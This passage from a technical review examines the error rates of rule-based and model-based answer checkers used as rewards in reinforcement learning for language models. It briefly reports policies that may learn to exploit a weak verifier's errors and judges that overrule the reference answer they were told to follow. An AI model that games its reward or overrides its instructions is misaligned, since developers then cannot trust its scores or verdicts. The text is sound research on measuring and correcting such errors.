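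The same team trained a verifier, CompassVerifier, partly on the easier disputed responses and partly on examples aimed at the error types the annotators had found. Liu and colleagues made sure the training and test sets had no items in common, but both sets come from the same pool of responses and follow the same labelling rules. In training, CompassVerifier could learn when a response counts as invalid or when an unsimplified answer is wrong, whereas a general model has to infer these rules from its prompt. A high score on VerifierBench might therefore partly reflect familiarity with its rules, so CompassVerifier's results on another team's labels are more informative.

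### Answers that are mathematical objects

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested CompassVerifier on more advanced mathematics. The answers to their problems are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, each of which can be written in many ways. Even simple differences can cause a rule-based checker to make mistakes. Math-Verify, for example, failed to recognise −4ni and −4in as equal because the order of the symbols and the LaTeX code for i differed.

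Aggarwal and colleagues built their test, Principia VerifyBench, from answers by two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared Math-Verify's verdicts with those of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and sampled 200 answers on which the two disagreed, 100 accepted only by Math-Verify and 100 only by o3. Two of eight annotators labelled each answer, with "I don't know" as an option. Aggarwal and colleagues kept the 168 answers on which both annotators gave the same verdict, 75 equivalent to the reference and 93 not.

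Because this selection contains only items on which the two verifiers disagree, exactly one of them is right each time. o3 agreed with the human labels on 94.05% of items, so Math-Verify had to score 5.95%. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the set is adversarial for Math-Verify. The 5.95% is not an estimate of its accuracy on advanced mathematics. An estimate would also require human labels for answers on which the two verifiers agree.

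Aggarwal and colleagues say they compared Math-Verify with 13 model-based verifiers, but their results list only nine. The next table gives counts calculated from the published precision and recall for most of the verifiers listed.

| Verifier | Agreement with humans | Wrong acceptances (of 93) | Wrong rejections (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 5.95% | 88 | 70 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 82.74% | 14 | 5 |
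| CompassVerifier, 3B | 81.55% | 5 | 26 |
| CompassVerifier, 7B | 88.69% | 4 | 15 |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | 91.66% | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.26% | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 2 | 6 |
| o3 | 94.05% | 5 | 5 |

The counts include 88 wrong answers that Math-Verify accepted, although rule-based checkers have a reputation for rarely making this error. The three failures that Aggarwal and colleagues print are all wrong rejections. Because they sampled equal numbers of disagreements in each direction, the 88 cases don't show how common wrong acceptances are. Even so, the cases mean that a developer can't assume Math-Verify's false positive rate is near zero when the answers are this complex.

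CompassVerifier wrongly accepted few answers here but rejected many correct ones, especially at 3B. The 32B version scored within one item of Qwen3-4B, a general model with an eighth as many parameters. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned verifiers' lower scores mainly to low recall, which is true of CompassVerifier but not of general-verifier, whose recall was 93.24%. General-verifier wrongly accepted more answers than any other model-based verifier in the table, and its figures are consistent only if it returned no usable verdict on about 10 of the 168 items.

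### Training with three verifiers

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards from Math-Verify, general-verifier or GPT-OSS-120B. They did this once with DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with mostly numerical answers, and once with their own Principia Collection, whose answers are mathematical objects. The table gives the trained models' average scores across all the test benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 13.31.

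| Verifier used in training | DeepScaleR | Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

When the answers were mostly numerical, the choice of verifier made little difference. On the Principia Collection, training with Math-Verify improved the model slightly, training with GPT-OSS-120B improved it a lot, and training with general-verifier left it worse than before. Aggarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious harm, but general-verifier was more than slightly imperfect. On the labelled test, it wrongly accepted 14 of 93 answers, compared with 2 for GPT-OSS-120B.

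Training with general-verifier also hurt performance on problems whose answers are easy to check. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, the model's score fell from 12.5% to 0.42%. The model may have learned to exploit the verifier's errors, as in Yan and colleagues' runs with weaker judges.

Part of GPT-OSS-120B's advantage may arise because Aggarwal and colleagues also used it to produce the Principia Collection's reference answers. It answered each problem eight times and judged which answers were equivalent, and the majority answer became the reference. It may therefore be unusually good at recognising answers that match those references. The comparison still supports using a strong general model as the verifier for such data, but one run with each verifier isn't enough to tell how much of the gain comes from more accurate verdicts.

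### Judges that overrule the reference

The main difficulty so far has been recognising that two answers are equivalent, but a judge can also reject an answer that plainly matches the reference because it treats the reference as wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The researchers changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell and gave the judge a response naming Bing Russell. The judge's instructions required it to accept the response, but its reasoning gave Shere Khan as the true answer, and it marked the response incorrect.

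Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA, and created a replacement for each reference answer. In the random condition, the replacement was an answer of the same type taken from a different question (a person for a person, a number for a number). In the plausible condition, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The researchers kept only replacements that all 13 of the judges being tested considered wrong when asked directly. Each question had one response that matched the original reference and another that matched the replacement, and they tested the judges with every combination of reference and response.

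The next table gives error rates for random replacements. In a wrong rejection, the judge rejected a response that matched the replacement. In a wrong acceptance, it accepted the originally correct response, which no longer matched the reference.

| Judge | NQ-Open: wrong rejections | NQ-Open: wrong acceptances | SciQ: wrong rejections | SciQ: wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 8.3% | 86.0% | 14.5% |
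| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | 8.2% | 67.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 25.1% | 35.4% | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.4% | 11.3% | 85.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 1.8% | 16.4% | 5.6% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 8.2% |

With the original references, GPT-4o had rejected only 5.5% of matching responses on NQ-Open. Plausible replacements caused fewer errors than random ones, but GPT-4o still rejected 28.8% of matching responses on NQ-Open and 39.5% on SciQ, a set of science questions. Most judges had their largest losses on SciQ. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are stable and models have learned them well.

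A further test supports the explanation that the judge's own knowledge causes the errors. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, the judge lost almost no accuracy. Losses were also larger when the replacement was a famous person and smaller when the question concerned a fast-changing fact.

GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset, which doesn't fit Lee and colleagues' description of the problem as a fundamental limitation of current judges. Thinking also nearly eliminated wrong rejections for Qwen-3-30B, though the model still accepted many responses that contradicted the replaced reference.

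Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss of accuracy on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random replacements but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible ones. Instructing it to rely only on the reference reduced the loss with random replacements to 34.1 points. Lee and colleagues read the reasoning for 50 items that GPT-4o had judged correctly without step-by-step reasoning but incorrectly with it. In all 50, it had used its own knowledge to override the reference.

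A real dataset would contain far fewer conflicts. If 5% of references contradicted what the judge knew and it rejected 73% of the responses that matched them, its overall false negative rate would rise by up to 3.7 points. Some of those references would be wrong, and a judge that overruled them would be factually right, though Lee and colleagues would count its verdict as an error. During training, however, the reward would depend on the judge's knowledge, and a policy that shared the judge's misconceptions would be rewarded for them. The judge could instead flag the conflict, with a label like Liu and colleagues' "invalid", so that the developer can check the reference before using the question.

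## Testing rule-based checkers with rewritten reference answers

Lee and colleagues chose the reference answers themselves, so they knew which verdicts were wrong without having annotators read every response. Xin's September 2026 audit of rule-based checkers uses a similar idea, but keeps the reference unchanged and submits a rewritten version of it as the response.

### How a rewrite replaces a label

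Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. A tester who doesn't know the correct output for an input can still check whether two outputs are related as they should be. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. If its output for n is r, its output for n + 1 should be r × (n + 1).

A rule-based checker should accept any rewrite of the reference answer that keeps its value and reject any that changes it, so the correct verdict is known when the rewrite is made. The test runs on ordinary CPUs.

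Xin wrote 43 rewrites in 14 categories and applied them to 4,990 distinct reference answers. Of these, 2,990 came from the datasets GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Xin generated the other 2,000, partly because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the datasets' answers. Running four checkers on the rewritten answers produced 307,420 verdicts, counting crashes and timeouts as verdicts.

The method guarantees that two answers have the same mathematical value, but not that both correctly answer the question. If the question asks for a fraction in lowest terms, 2/4 is wrong even though it equals 1/2. Xin counts every rejection of an unreduced fraction as an error if the checker is meant to handle such fractions. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2 when the reference is the interval (1, 2). According to its documentation, this is deliberate, because a model asked to solve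 an inequality could otherwise earn a reward by copying the inequality from the question. A test that rewrote intervals as inequalities would count these deliberate rejections as errors.

### Acceptance rates for four checkers

Two of the four checkers are configurations of Math-Verify, one that extracts LaTeX expressions and one that extracts only plain expressions such as 1/2. The third, a string checker derived from the DeepSeek-Math code, strips formatting and compares the remaining text. The fourth is a cascade that compares the two answers as text, then as numbers and finally as symbolic expressions in SymPy.

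Xin scored each checker only on the categories it is designed to handle. The last column of the table also includes the other categories, using the rejection rates Xin reports for them.

| Checker | Pairs scored | Accepted | Accepted out of all 31,266 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| String checker | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| SymPy cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
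| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 41.7% |

Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a difference on identical inputs, but the number of pairs varies from 22,953 to 31,266. The string checker's score leaves out 2,696 sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. On the full set of pairs, the string checker loses its clear lead and does about as well as the cascade, but Xin's main conclusion still holds because the gap between the best and worst checkers grows from 41 points to nearly 46.

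Leaving out categories is reasonable when the aim is to find bugs, since rejecting a set isn't a bug in a checker that was never meant to parse sets. A developer choosing a checker for training also needs the error rate with those categories included, because a policy that gives a correct answer as a set loses its reward whether the rejection is a bug or a known limitation.

In Xin's results without the 2,000 generated answers, the top two checkers change places, with the cascade at 88.3% and the string checker at 87.8%, although Xin concludes that the order of the checkers stays the same. Math-Verify reaches 84.1% in its LaTeX configuration and 57.5% in its plain one.

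### Rejections and crashes

The cascade accepted 27,299 of the 31,266 pairs and failed to parse the rest, so its coverage is 87.3% and its acceptance rate on the pairs it judged is 100%. The other three checkers returned a verdict on every pair, so their failures are all rejections.

Xin ran each check in a separate process with a five-second limit. Because the cascade couldn't parse any of the rewritten sets or unreduced fractions, Xin reports its error rate in those categories as not available instead of zero.

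Whether a checker crashes or rejects an answer matters to anyone repairing the checker, because parsing failures and faulty comparisons occur in different parts of the code. The distinction matters less for training a policy if the training code gives a reward of 0 in both cases.

The published figures imply that the cascade and the string checker fail on almost exactly the same pairs, although Xin concludes that they fail for opposite reasons. The string checker rejected about 4,080 of the 31,266 pairs. The two disagreed on only 0.4% of the pairs that the cascade judged, which accounts for about 110 of those rejections. The other 3,970 or so must come from the 3,967 pairs that the cascade couldn't parse. The cascade probably accepts a pair when the two strings match and crashes when it has to interpret the LaTeX. If so, its perfect record on the pairs it judged is weak evidence of its ability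 to recognise different forms of the same answer.

Math-Verify fails on different pairs. A similar calculation from the disagreement rates shows that only about 270 pairs, or 0.9%, were rejected by both its LaTeX configuration and the string checker. A developer who accepted an answer whenever either checker did would therefore have accepted about 99% of the rewritten answers, but would also have accepted any wrong answer that either checker accepted.

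### Full stops, line breaks and sets

Whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in its plain configuration. Both configurations accepted a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. Xin concludes that the problem is mostly careless string handling, which is easy to fix, rather than the difficulty of parsing mathematics.

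However, whitespace and punctuation also make up half of the test (15,704 of the 31,266 pairs). The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of these pairs and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but there were only 634 sets. If every category had contained the same number of pairs, whitespace and punctuation would have caused about 40% of the failures, sets another 40%, and delimiters (such as resizable brackets) nearly all of the rest. Sets are rare in the datasets Xin used, so giving whitespace more weight may be fair for those datasets, but it would be misleading for one like Aggarwal and colleagues' Principia Collection, where sets are one of the main types of answer.

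The plain configuration rejected 7,852 of the whitespace and punctuation pairs, which is exactly half. This suggests that it always rejects certain rewrites and always accepts the others. If so, the 50% rate depends mainly on which rewrites Xin chose, and adding another that the configuration accepts would lower it. The confidence interval of 49.2% to 50.8% doesn't account for this, because it treats the pairs as independent trials when they may be a few rewrites repeated thousands of times.

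It is also unclear how often these strings would occur in training. A policy usually writes a full solution and puts the answer in a box, with any full stop after the closing bracket, so a checker that extracts the contents of the box leaves the full stop out. According to its documentation, Math-Verify extracts LaTeX only from inside a mathematical environment, such as dollar signs or a box. Xin prints the test answers without these delimiters, and the paper does not explain whether the audit added them before calling the library. If it didn't, or if it put them in an unusual place, the formatting of the test answers could have caused some of the rejections.

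The false-negative rate on real outputs could be higher or lower than the measured rates, so these are not necessarily the lower bound that Xin calls them. For example, a model that never ends its boxed answer with a full stop will avoid the rejections caused by that full stop. Measuring the real rate requires responses from actual models. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) uses such responses to measure the recall of rule-based checkers, and other researchers have re-judged answers that checkers rejected.

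### A tolerance that grows with the answer

The audit's clearest false positive comes from the cascade's numerical step. It accepts a response if it differs from the reference by no more than one part in 10,000. A tolerance like this allows for rounding, so that 3.1416 can match π. But because it is relative, the permitted error grows with the answer:

permitted error = 0.0001 × reference answer

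For a reference of 1,000, the permitted error is 0.1, so the cascade rejects 1,001. For 10,000, it is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes. If the correct answer is 479,001,600, the number of ways to arrange 12 different objects in a row, the cascade would accept any whole number within 47,900 of it.

Xin's results match this calculation. The cascade accepted all 206 off-by-one answers where the reference was 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 where it was below 10,000. The overall false positive rate was 16.0% (206 of 1,287), but this reflects the mix of answers in the test more than the checker itself. On a dataset whose answers were all below 10,000, the same test would have found no false positives.

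The mix of answers is unlikely to match a real dataset. Xin used distinct reference answers, so an answer of 2 counts once even if hundreds of questions share it, and large numbers get more weight than they have in a typical set of questions. Whatever the mix, the fix is to require whole numbers to match exactly and keep the tolerance for decimals.

The other three checkers accepted none of the 1,287 off-by-one answers, so their error rate on this kind of mistake is probably at most about 0.2%. But adding one to a number is an easy change to detect, and it is the only meaning-changing rewrite for which the paper gives acceptance rates. Math-Verify wrongly accepted 88 answers in Aggarwal and colleagues' test, where the answers were more complex and the mistakes came from models. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence about false negatives than about false positives.

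### Comparing a reference answer with itself

Xin presents the audit as a breakdown of a figure from a chapter on parsing LaTeX in Hugging Face's *evaluation guidebook*. The LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, relied on SymPy to compare answers on MATH. When the Hugging Face team gave it each reference answer as both the reference and the response, it accepted only about 94% of them.

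This test is simpler than Xin's because the two strings are identical. The failures shown in the guidebook involve answers that SymPy couldn't parse. One is the interval [0, 1), which failed because the parser required a square closing bracket. Another contains a misspelt LaTeX command for infinity.

Xin places the 94% near the top of the range from 53.8% to 95.2% and takes this as a sign that the figure describes one implementation, not the task. The conclusion is reasonable, but the figures aren't on the same scale, because the 94% is the share of unchanged answers that a checker accepts, while the others also depend on which rewrites Xin included. The audit also doesn't refute Hugging Face's explanation that LaTeX parsing was to blame. It adds no full stops, so it can't find failures caused by them, and the cascade couldn't parse any of the rewritten sets, which is much the same problem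 as the one with [0, 1).

The Hugging Face team considered extending SymPy's grammar but instead added a string comparison, so that identical answers would match even if SymPy couldn't parse them. This raised the scores of all 25 models listed in the guidebook by 2.0 to 3.1 points, and no model moved more than three places in the ranking. The gains are about what we would expect if 94% of reference answers match themselves. A model that solves half the problems should lose about 3 points to the 6% that don't, and the model that scored 50.68% after the fix had gained 3.1.

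However, comparing answers with themselves can't reveal when a checker fails to find the answer in a response, and such failures can affect scores much more. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that switching to Math-Verify more than doubled the mathematics scores of Qwen models and almost tripled those of DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a box, and the old checker couldn't extract them.

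### How settings change a score

Xin's two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the meaning-preserving pairs, but that figure includes categories that the plain configuration isn't designed to handle. Based on the published rates, they disagreed on between 33% and 37% of the pairs in categories that both are meant to handle. For scientific notation, the LaTeX configuration accepted all 326 answers and the plain one accepted none.

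According to its documentation, Math-Verify uses both kinds of extraction by default, so neither configuration matches the default, although Xin describes LaTeX extraction as the default. Hugging Face recommends using both on model responses unless the developer controls the output format. For rewards, it recommends stricter settings that don't repair malformed LaTeX, so that the policy learns to write valid LaTeX. Some rejections of mathematically correct answers are therefore intentional in training, though they would be errors in a benchmark score.

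Settings can also determine whether a model appears to have improved. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from CRISP, its authors' own method for training models to give shorter responses. Qwen3-8B answered each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 eight times, both before and after 100 steps of CRISP training, and three checkers scored every response.

| Checker | Before training | After training |
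|---|---|---|
| String comparison, reads only an "Answer:" line | 18.55% | 84.97% |
| String comparison, also reads a boxed answer | 78.15% | 85.70% |
| Math-Verify, default extraction | 96.35% | 93.00% |

The prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the untrained model usually put its answer in a box, so the first checker missed most of its answers. Reading the box added 59.6 points, and replacing string comparison with Math-Verify added another 18.2. On AIME, where the answers are whole numbers, the switch to Math-Verify added only 1.3 to 3.3 points for the two model sizes tested.

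CRISP training made the model's responses shorter and its answers plainer. The trained model wrote 1/2 without LaTeX formatting more often, and sometimes gave only the "Answer:" line. Its score therefore rose by 66 points with the first checker and fell by more than 3 with Math-Verify. Much of that drop came from answers that Math-Verify didn't extract, such as words and fractions without LaTeX delimiters. When the developers put the text after "Answer:" in a box and reran Math-Verify, it accepted 129 more of the 4,000 responses, which raised the trained model's score to 96.2%. The same step added at most 0.7 points to the untrained model's score, so the remaining difference is less than one point.

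The responses have no human labels, so these scores don't give exact error rates. But they show that a checker's false negative rate can change a good deal during training just because the model starts writing its answers differently.

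## Re-judging answers a checker has already accepted or rejected

When two checkers score the same responses differently, someone has to judge the responses again to find out which verdicts were wrong. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) re-judged a large set of responses that a checker had rejected. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write four responses to each question in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a set of over 250,000 mathematics problems. They scored the responses with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, and kept about 226,000 that had a boxed answer but failed the check.

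Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then compared each of these answers with the reference. Xu and colleagues counted a response as correct only if both models accepted it, which was true of 87,000 responses (38.5%). They reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and agreed with the models on 199, so this group probably contains few incorrect responses. They did not review the other 139,000 in the same way, and some of those may be correct.

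Grok-3-mini also sorted the affected questions by cause. The most common cause was ordinary language in the reference or the response, followed by formatting (such as a missing space) and notation (such as an interval written as an inequality). Math-Verify rejects some inequalities on purpose, so not every developer would count all of these rejections as errors.

The 38.5% is a false omission rate. It can't be compared with a false negative rate, because the audit left out the correct responses that Prime Verifier had accepted. The false negative rate can be roughly estimated from the size of the dataset. Four responses to each of 250,000 questions make a million. If nearly all of them had a boxed answer, Prime Verifier accepted about 774,000 responses and rejected about 87,000 correct ones. If all the accepted responses were correct, its false negative rate was 87,000 ÷ 861,000, or about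 10%. For the rate to be 38.5%, it would have had to accept only 139,000 responses. The paper's abstract gives 38% as a share of all model-generated responses, but on the same estimate that share would be about 9%.

### Training with the rejections repaired

Wrong rejections do the most damage when a checker rejects every response to a question, because GRPO then learns nothing from that question's rewards. Xu and colleagues had the two language models re-judge the responses that two policies wrote during training. Early on, Prime Verifier rejected every response to about half the questions, while the language models found no correct response to 35%. The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because Xu and colleagues had picked questions on which Prime Verifier accepted only one of the four earlier responses. This selects difficult questions, but also ones whose answers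 the checker tends to misjudge.

Running two large judges throughout training takes too much compute, so the researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters, TinyV, on the judges' verdicts. TinyV re-judges only the responses that Prime Verifier rejects, which adds about 6% overhead to training. The next table compares policies trained with and without TinyV on 5,000 questions where the audit had found wrong rejections.

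| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The clear gains are on HardVerify-Math, 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are difficult to verify. On the other three tests, the differences are about one point either way, apart from a rise of nearly five points on AMC. The AMC percentages fit a test of 83 questions, so that rise is only four more correct answers. Prime Verifier also scored those three tests, and it would have missed any improvement in answers that it can't recognise. Correcting wrong rejections seems to help mainly with the kinds of question where the checker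 had been failing to reward correct answers.

### Sampling both sides of a reward log

To estimate both error rates, an auditor can label separate random samples of the acceptances and rejections, then scale each result up to the whole log. For example, if a log contains 100,000 rewards, of which 60,000 are acceptances, the auditor might label 400 acceptances and 400 rejections.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
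|---|---|---|
| Responses in the log | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Responses labelled | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong verdicts found | 12 (3%) | 40 (10%) |
| Estimated wrong verdicts in the log | 1,800 | 4,000 |
| Estimated right verdicts in the log | 58,200 | 36,000 |

The wrong responses in the log are the 1,800 that the checker accepted and the 36,000 that it rejected. The correct ones are the 58,200 it accepted and the 4,000 it rejected. The two rates are therefore:

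false positive rate = 1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 36,000) = 4.8%

false negative rate = 4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 58,200) = 6.4%

With samples of this size, the 95% interval is about 3% to 8% for the false positive rate and about 5% to 8% for the false negative rate.

Scaling up matters because the sample has equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers and the log does not. Rates calculated directly from the 800 labels would be 3.2% and 9.3%. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) gives unscaled figures from a similar sample of 5,556 labelled responses, which Xin chose by the form of the answer and by whether several rule-based checkers agreed. Exact string matching was right on 75.9% of the sample, and string matching after some clean-up on 89.5%, so the two disagreed on at least 13.6% of it. In the full set of nearly 200,000 responses, they accepted 24.7% and 26.0%. The second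 checker should accept everything the first does, so they disagreed on only about 1.3% of the full set. The 75.9% therefore mostly reflects how many awkward cases Xin put in the sample.

Mistakes by the labeller also distort the estimates. Suppose the checker's true false positive rate is 4.8% and its true false negative rate is 6.4%, and the labeller mislabels 2% of the correct responses and 2% of the wrong ones. The labeller would call about 4.9% of the acceptances wrong instead of 3%, and 11.6% of the rejections correct instead of 10%. The estimated false positive rate would then be 7.6% on average and the estimated false negative rate 7.5%, so the auditor might conclude that the checker was equally prone to both errors. If the auditor knows how often the labeller makes mistakes, the correction described earlier for TinyV's verdicts removes this bias.

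That correction doesn't work if the labeller and the verifier tend to make the same mistakes. If a language model labels the log and wrongly accepts the same kind of response as the verifier, it might find only six of the 12 wrong acceptances, and the estimated false positive rate would fall to 2.4%.

### Audits of both verdicts on a policy's responses

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, audited both accepted and rejected answers for a task without a single reference answer. They took theorems from undergraduate mathematics, removed one condition from each so that it became false, and trained a policy to write a counterexample (which they call a witness). For the claim that every prime number is odd, 2 is a witness. For each false theorem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short program to check whether a proposed witness meets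 the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion.

The researchers planned to test these programs directly but audited their verdicts instead. The programs use shortcuts, such as checking a finite number of cases. These shortcuts are incomplete in theory but may still give the right verdict on the witnesses that a policy actually writes. One researcher judged 177 witnesses from several versions of the policy and found that two of the 101 acceptances and two of the 76 rejections were wrong.

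Zouak and colleagues call the 2% of acceptances that were wrong a false-accept rate, but it is one minus precision, not a false positive rate. For policies that had already trained against the verifier, it is also an estimate of the exploitation rate. The result is encouraging, but 101 acceptances are too few to rule out a rate of nearly 7%. For rejections, the upper limit on the error rate is about 9%. The researchers found no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the programs, though with a sample this small they could easily have missed a trick that worked on only one or two theorems. The audit also can't show what would happen if further training led the policy to witnesses that the shortcuts don't cover.

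*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* measures how often several incomplete verifiers are wrong, both when they accept an answer and when they reject one. It uses responses generated before any reinforcement learning. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Wrong responses it rejected | Acceptances that were wrong | Rejections that were wrong |
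|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | public code tests | 87.9% | 64.5% | 0% |
| LiveCodeBench | public code tests | 89.2% | 24.0% | 0% |
| CodeContests | public code tests | 91.3% | 20.7% | 0% |
| ZebraLogic | constraint checks | 34.8% | 73.0% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench | the model itself | 12.5% | 46.3% | 4.2% |

The tests for TACO and LiveCodeBench catch almost the same share of wrong programs, but nearly two thirds of the programs accepted on TACO are wrong, compared with a quarter on LiveCodeBench. The difference arises because the model writes correct programs less often on TACO. The figures imply that about 6% of its TACO programs were correct, compared with about 26% of its LiveCodeBench programs.

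On OlympiadBench, the 4.2% is again a false omission rate. The model rejected only about 6% of its own responses, so it wrongly rejected roughly one in 200 correct responses. The zeros in the last column were inferred rather than measured, by assuming that the public tests and constraint checks cover only what any correct response must satisfy.

### A running estimate of the false negative rate

An audit after training can't help a developer adjust the rewards while training is still going on. Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate at every step by sending a random 10% of the checker's rejections to TinyV. Each rejection that TinyV overturns then stands for ten:

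estimated false negatives = overturned rejections ÷ 0.1

estimated false negative rate = estimated false negatives ÷ (estimated false negatives + acceptances)

Suppose the checker accepts half of a batch of 1,024 responses. About 51 of the 512 rejections go to TinyV. If it overturns five of them, that suggests about 50 wrong rejections in the whole batch, and the estimate is 50 ÷ 562, or 8.9%. A sixth overturned rejection would raise it to 10.5%. To reduce this noise, the researchers give the new estimate a weight of 10% and the previous average 90%. The result is about as steady as an average over 19 steps, but it takes several steps to reflect a change in the rate.

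The second formula counts every acceptance as correct, so if the checker accepts wrong responses, the estimate of its false negative rate will be too low. TinyV's own errors raise the estimate, especially when the policy is weak. For example, a checker that made no errors might reject 922 of 1,024 responses (90%). TinyV passes about 3% of wrong responses, so if it judged all 922, it would pass about 28. With only 102 acceptances, the estimated false negative rate would be 21% instead of zero.

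Cai and colleagues' totals suggest that something like this may have happened, or that the checker was very poor. In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 9.3% of all responses were rejected by the checker and sent to TinyV, which overturned 27% of those rejections. If the run used the 10% sampling rate throughout, the checker rejected about 93% of the responses, and the formula gives an average false negative rate of nearly 80%. The earlier rough estimate for a similar checker on MATH-500 was 21%. Labeling a few hundred of the overturned rejections would show whether TinyV was right.

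The developers can use TinyV's verdicts in two ways. They can restore the reward for each overturned rejection, or use the estimated rate to weight each response's effect on the policy. In the second method, an accepted response gets the estimated rate as its weight, and a rejected one gets that rate minus one. At an estimated rate of 10%, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9, so the policy learns mainly from rejections. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

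| Model | Checker alone | Rewards restored | Rewards restored and weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Restoring rewards lowered the average for three of the four models, whereas Xu and colleagues reported gains. One possible reason is that TinyV received only a tenth of the rejections here. Another is that the training questions came from DeepScaleR, where most answers are plain numbers, so there should be fewer wrong rejections to correct.

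Changing the weights as well improved all four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. The running estimate may not be the cause, because the method also drops GRPO's usual step of subtracting the group's mean reward. When Cai and colleagues planted errors at a known rate and gave the method a wrong value for that rate, accuracy changed very little. A run with real errors and a fixed guess for the rate would show whether the running estimate is worth the extra calls to TinyV.

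### Errors that cluster within a group

Repeated responses to one question often share the form of their final answer, so a checker that fails on one may fail on all of them. Xin looked for this in 24,998 groups of eight responses that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote to questions from three mathematics datasets. The result is the correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier, which a standard formula from survey research converts into an effective number of independent responses:

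effective number = 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

An auditor would therefore learn little more from labelling all eight responses to one question than from labelling two responses to different questions. The log of 100,000 rewards in the earlier example would contain 12,500 groups of eight, so few of 400 responses drawn at random would share a group.

The correlation varies with the form of the answer. It is almost zero for answers with a unit written in LaTeX text, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. In a partial run with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the overall correlation was 0.66.

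However, 0.53 may overstate how much checker errors cluster. One reason, which Xin acknowledges, is that questions differ in difficulty. Another is that the study calculates the correlation from the checkers' verdicts against the reference answers, without using the human labels. If it counts rejections of wrong responses as errors, much of the 0.53 comes from the model's tendency to fail all eight times on a difficult question. The correlation is 0.38 even for small plain numbers, which checkers seldom misread, and this makes the explanation more plausible.

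Clustering also changes what an error does in training. If a checker wrongly rejects all eight correct responses to a question, the question contributes nothing to training. If it rejects only two of the eight, the update makes those two correct responses less likely. Two checkers with the same false negative rate could therefore affect a policy quite differently. Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between correlated errors and group size as an unstudied question.

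### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

The zeros for public code tests depended on the assumption that a correct program passes every test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how often that assumption can fail. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. The tests come from the project's own fix for the problem, so they sometimes require details that aren't in the description. In one task, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention, so a solution that fixes the problem without creating a function of that name will fail.

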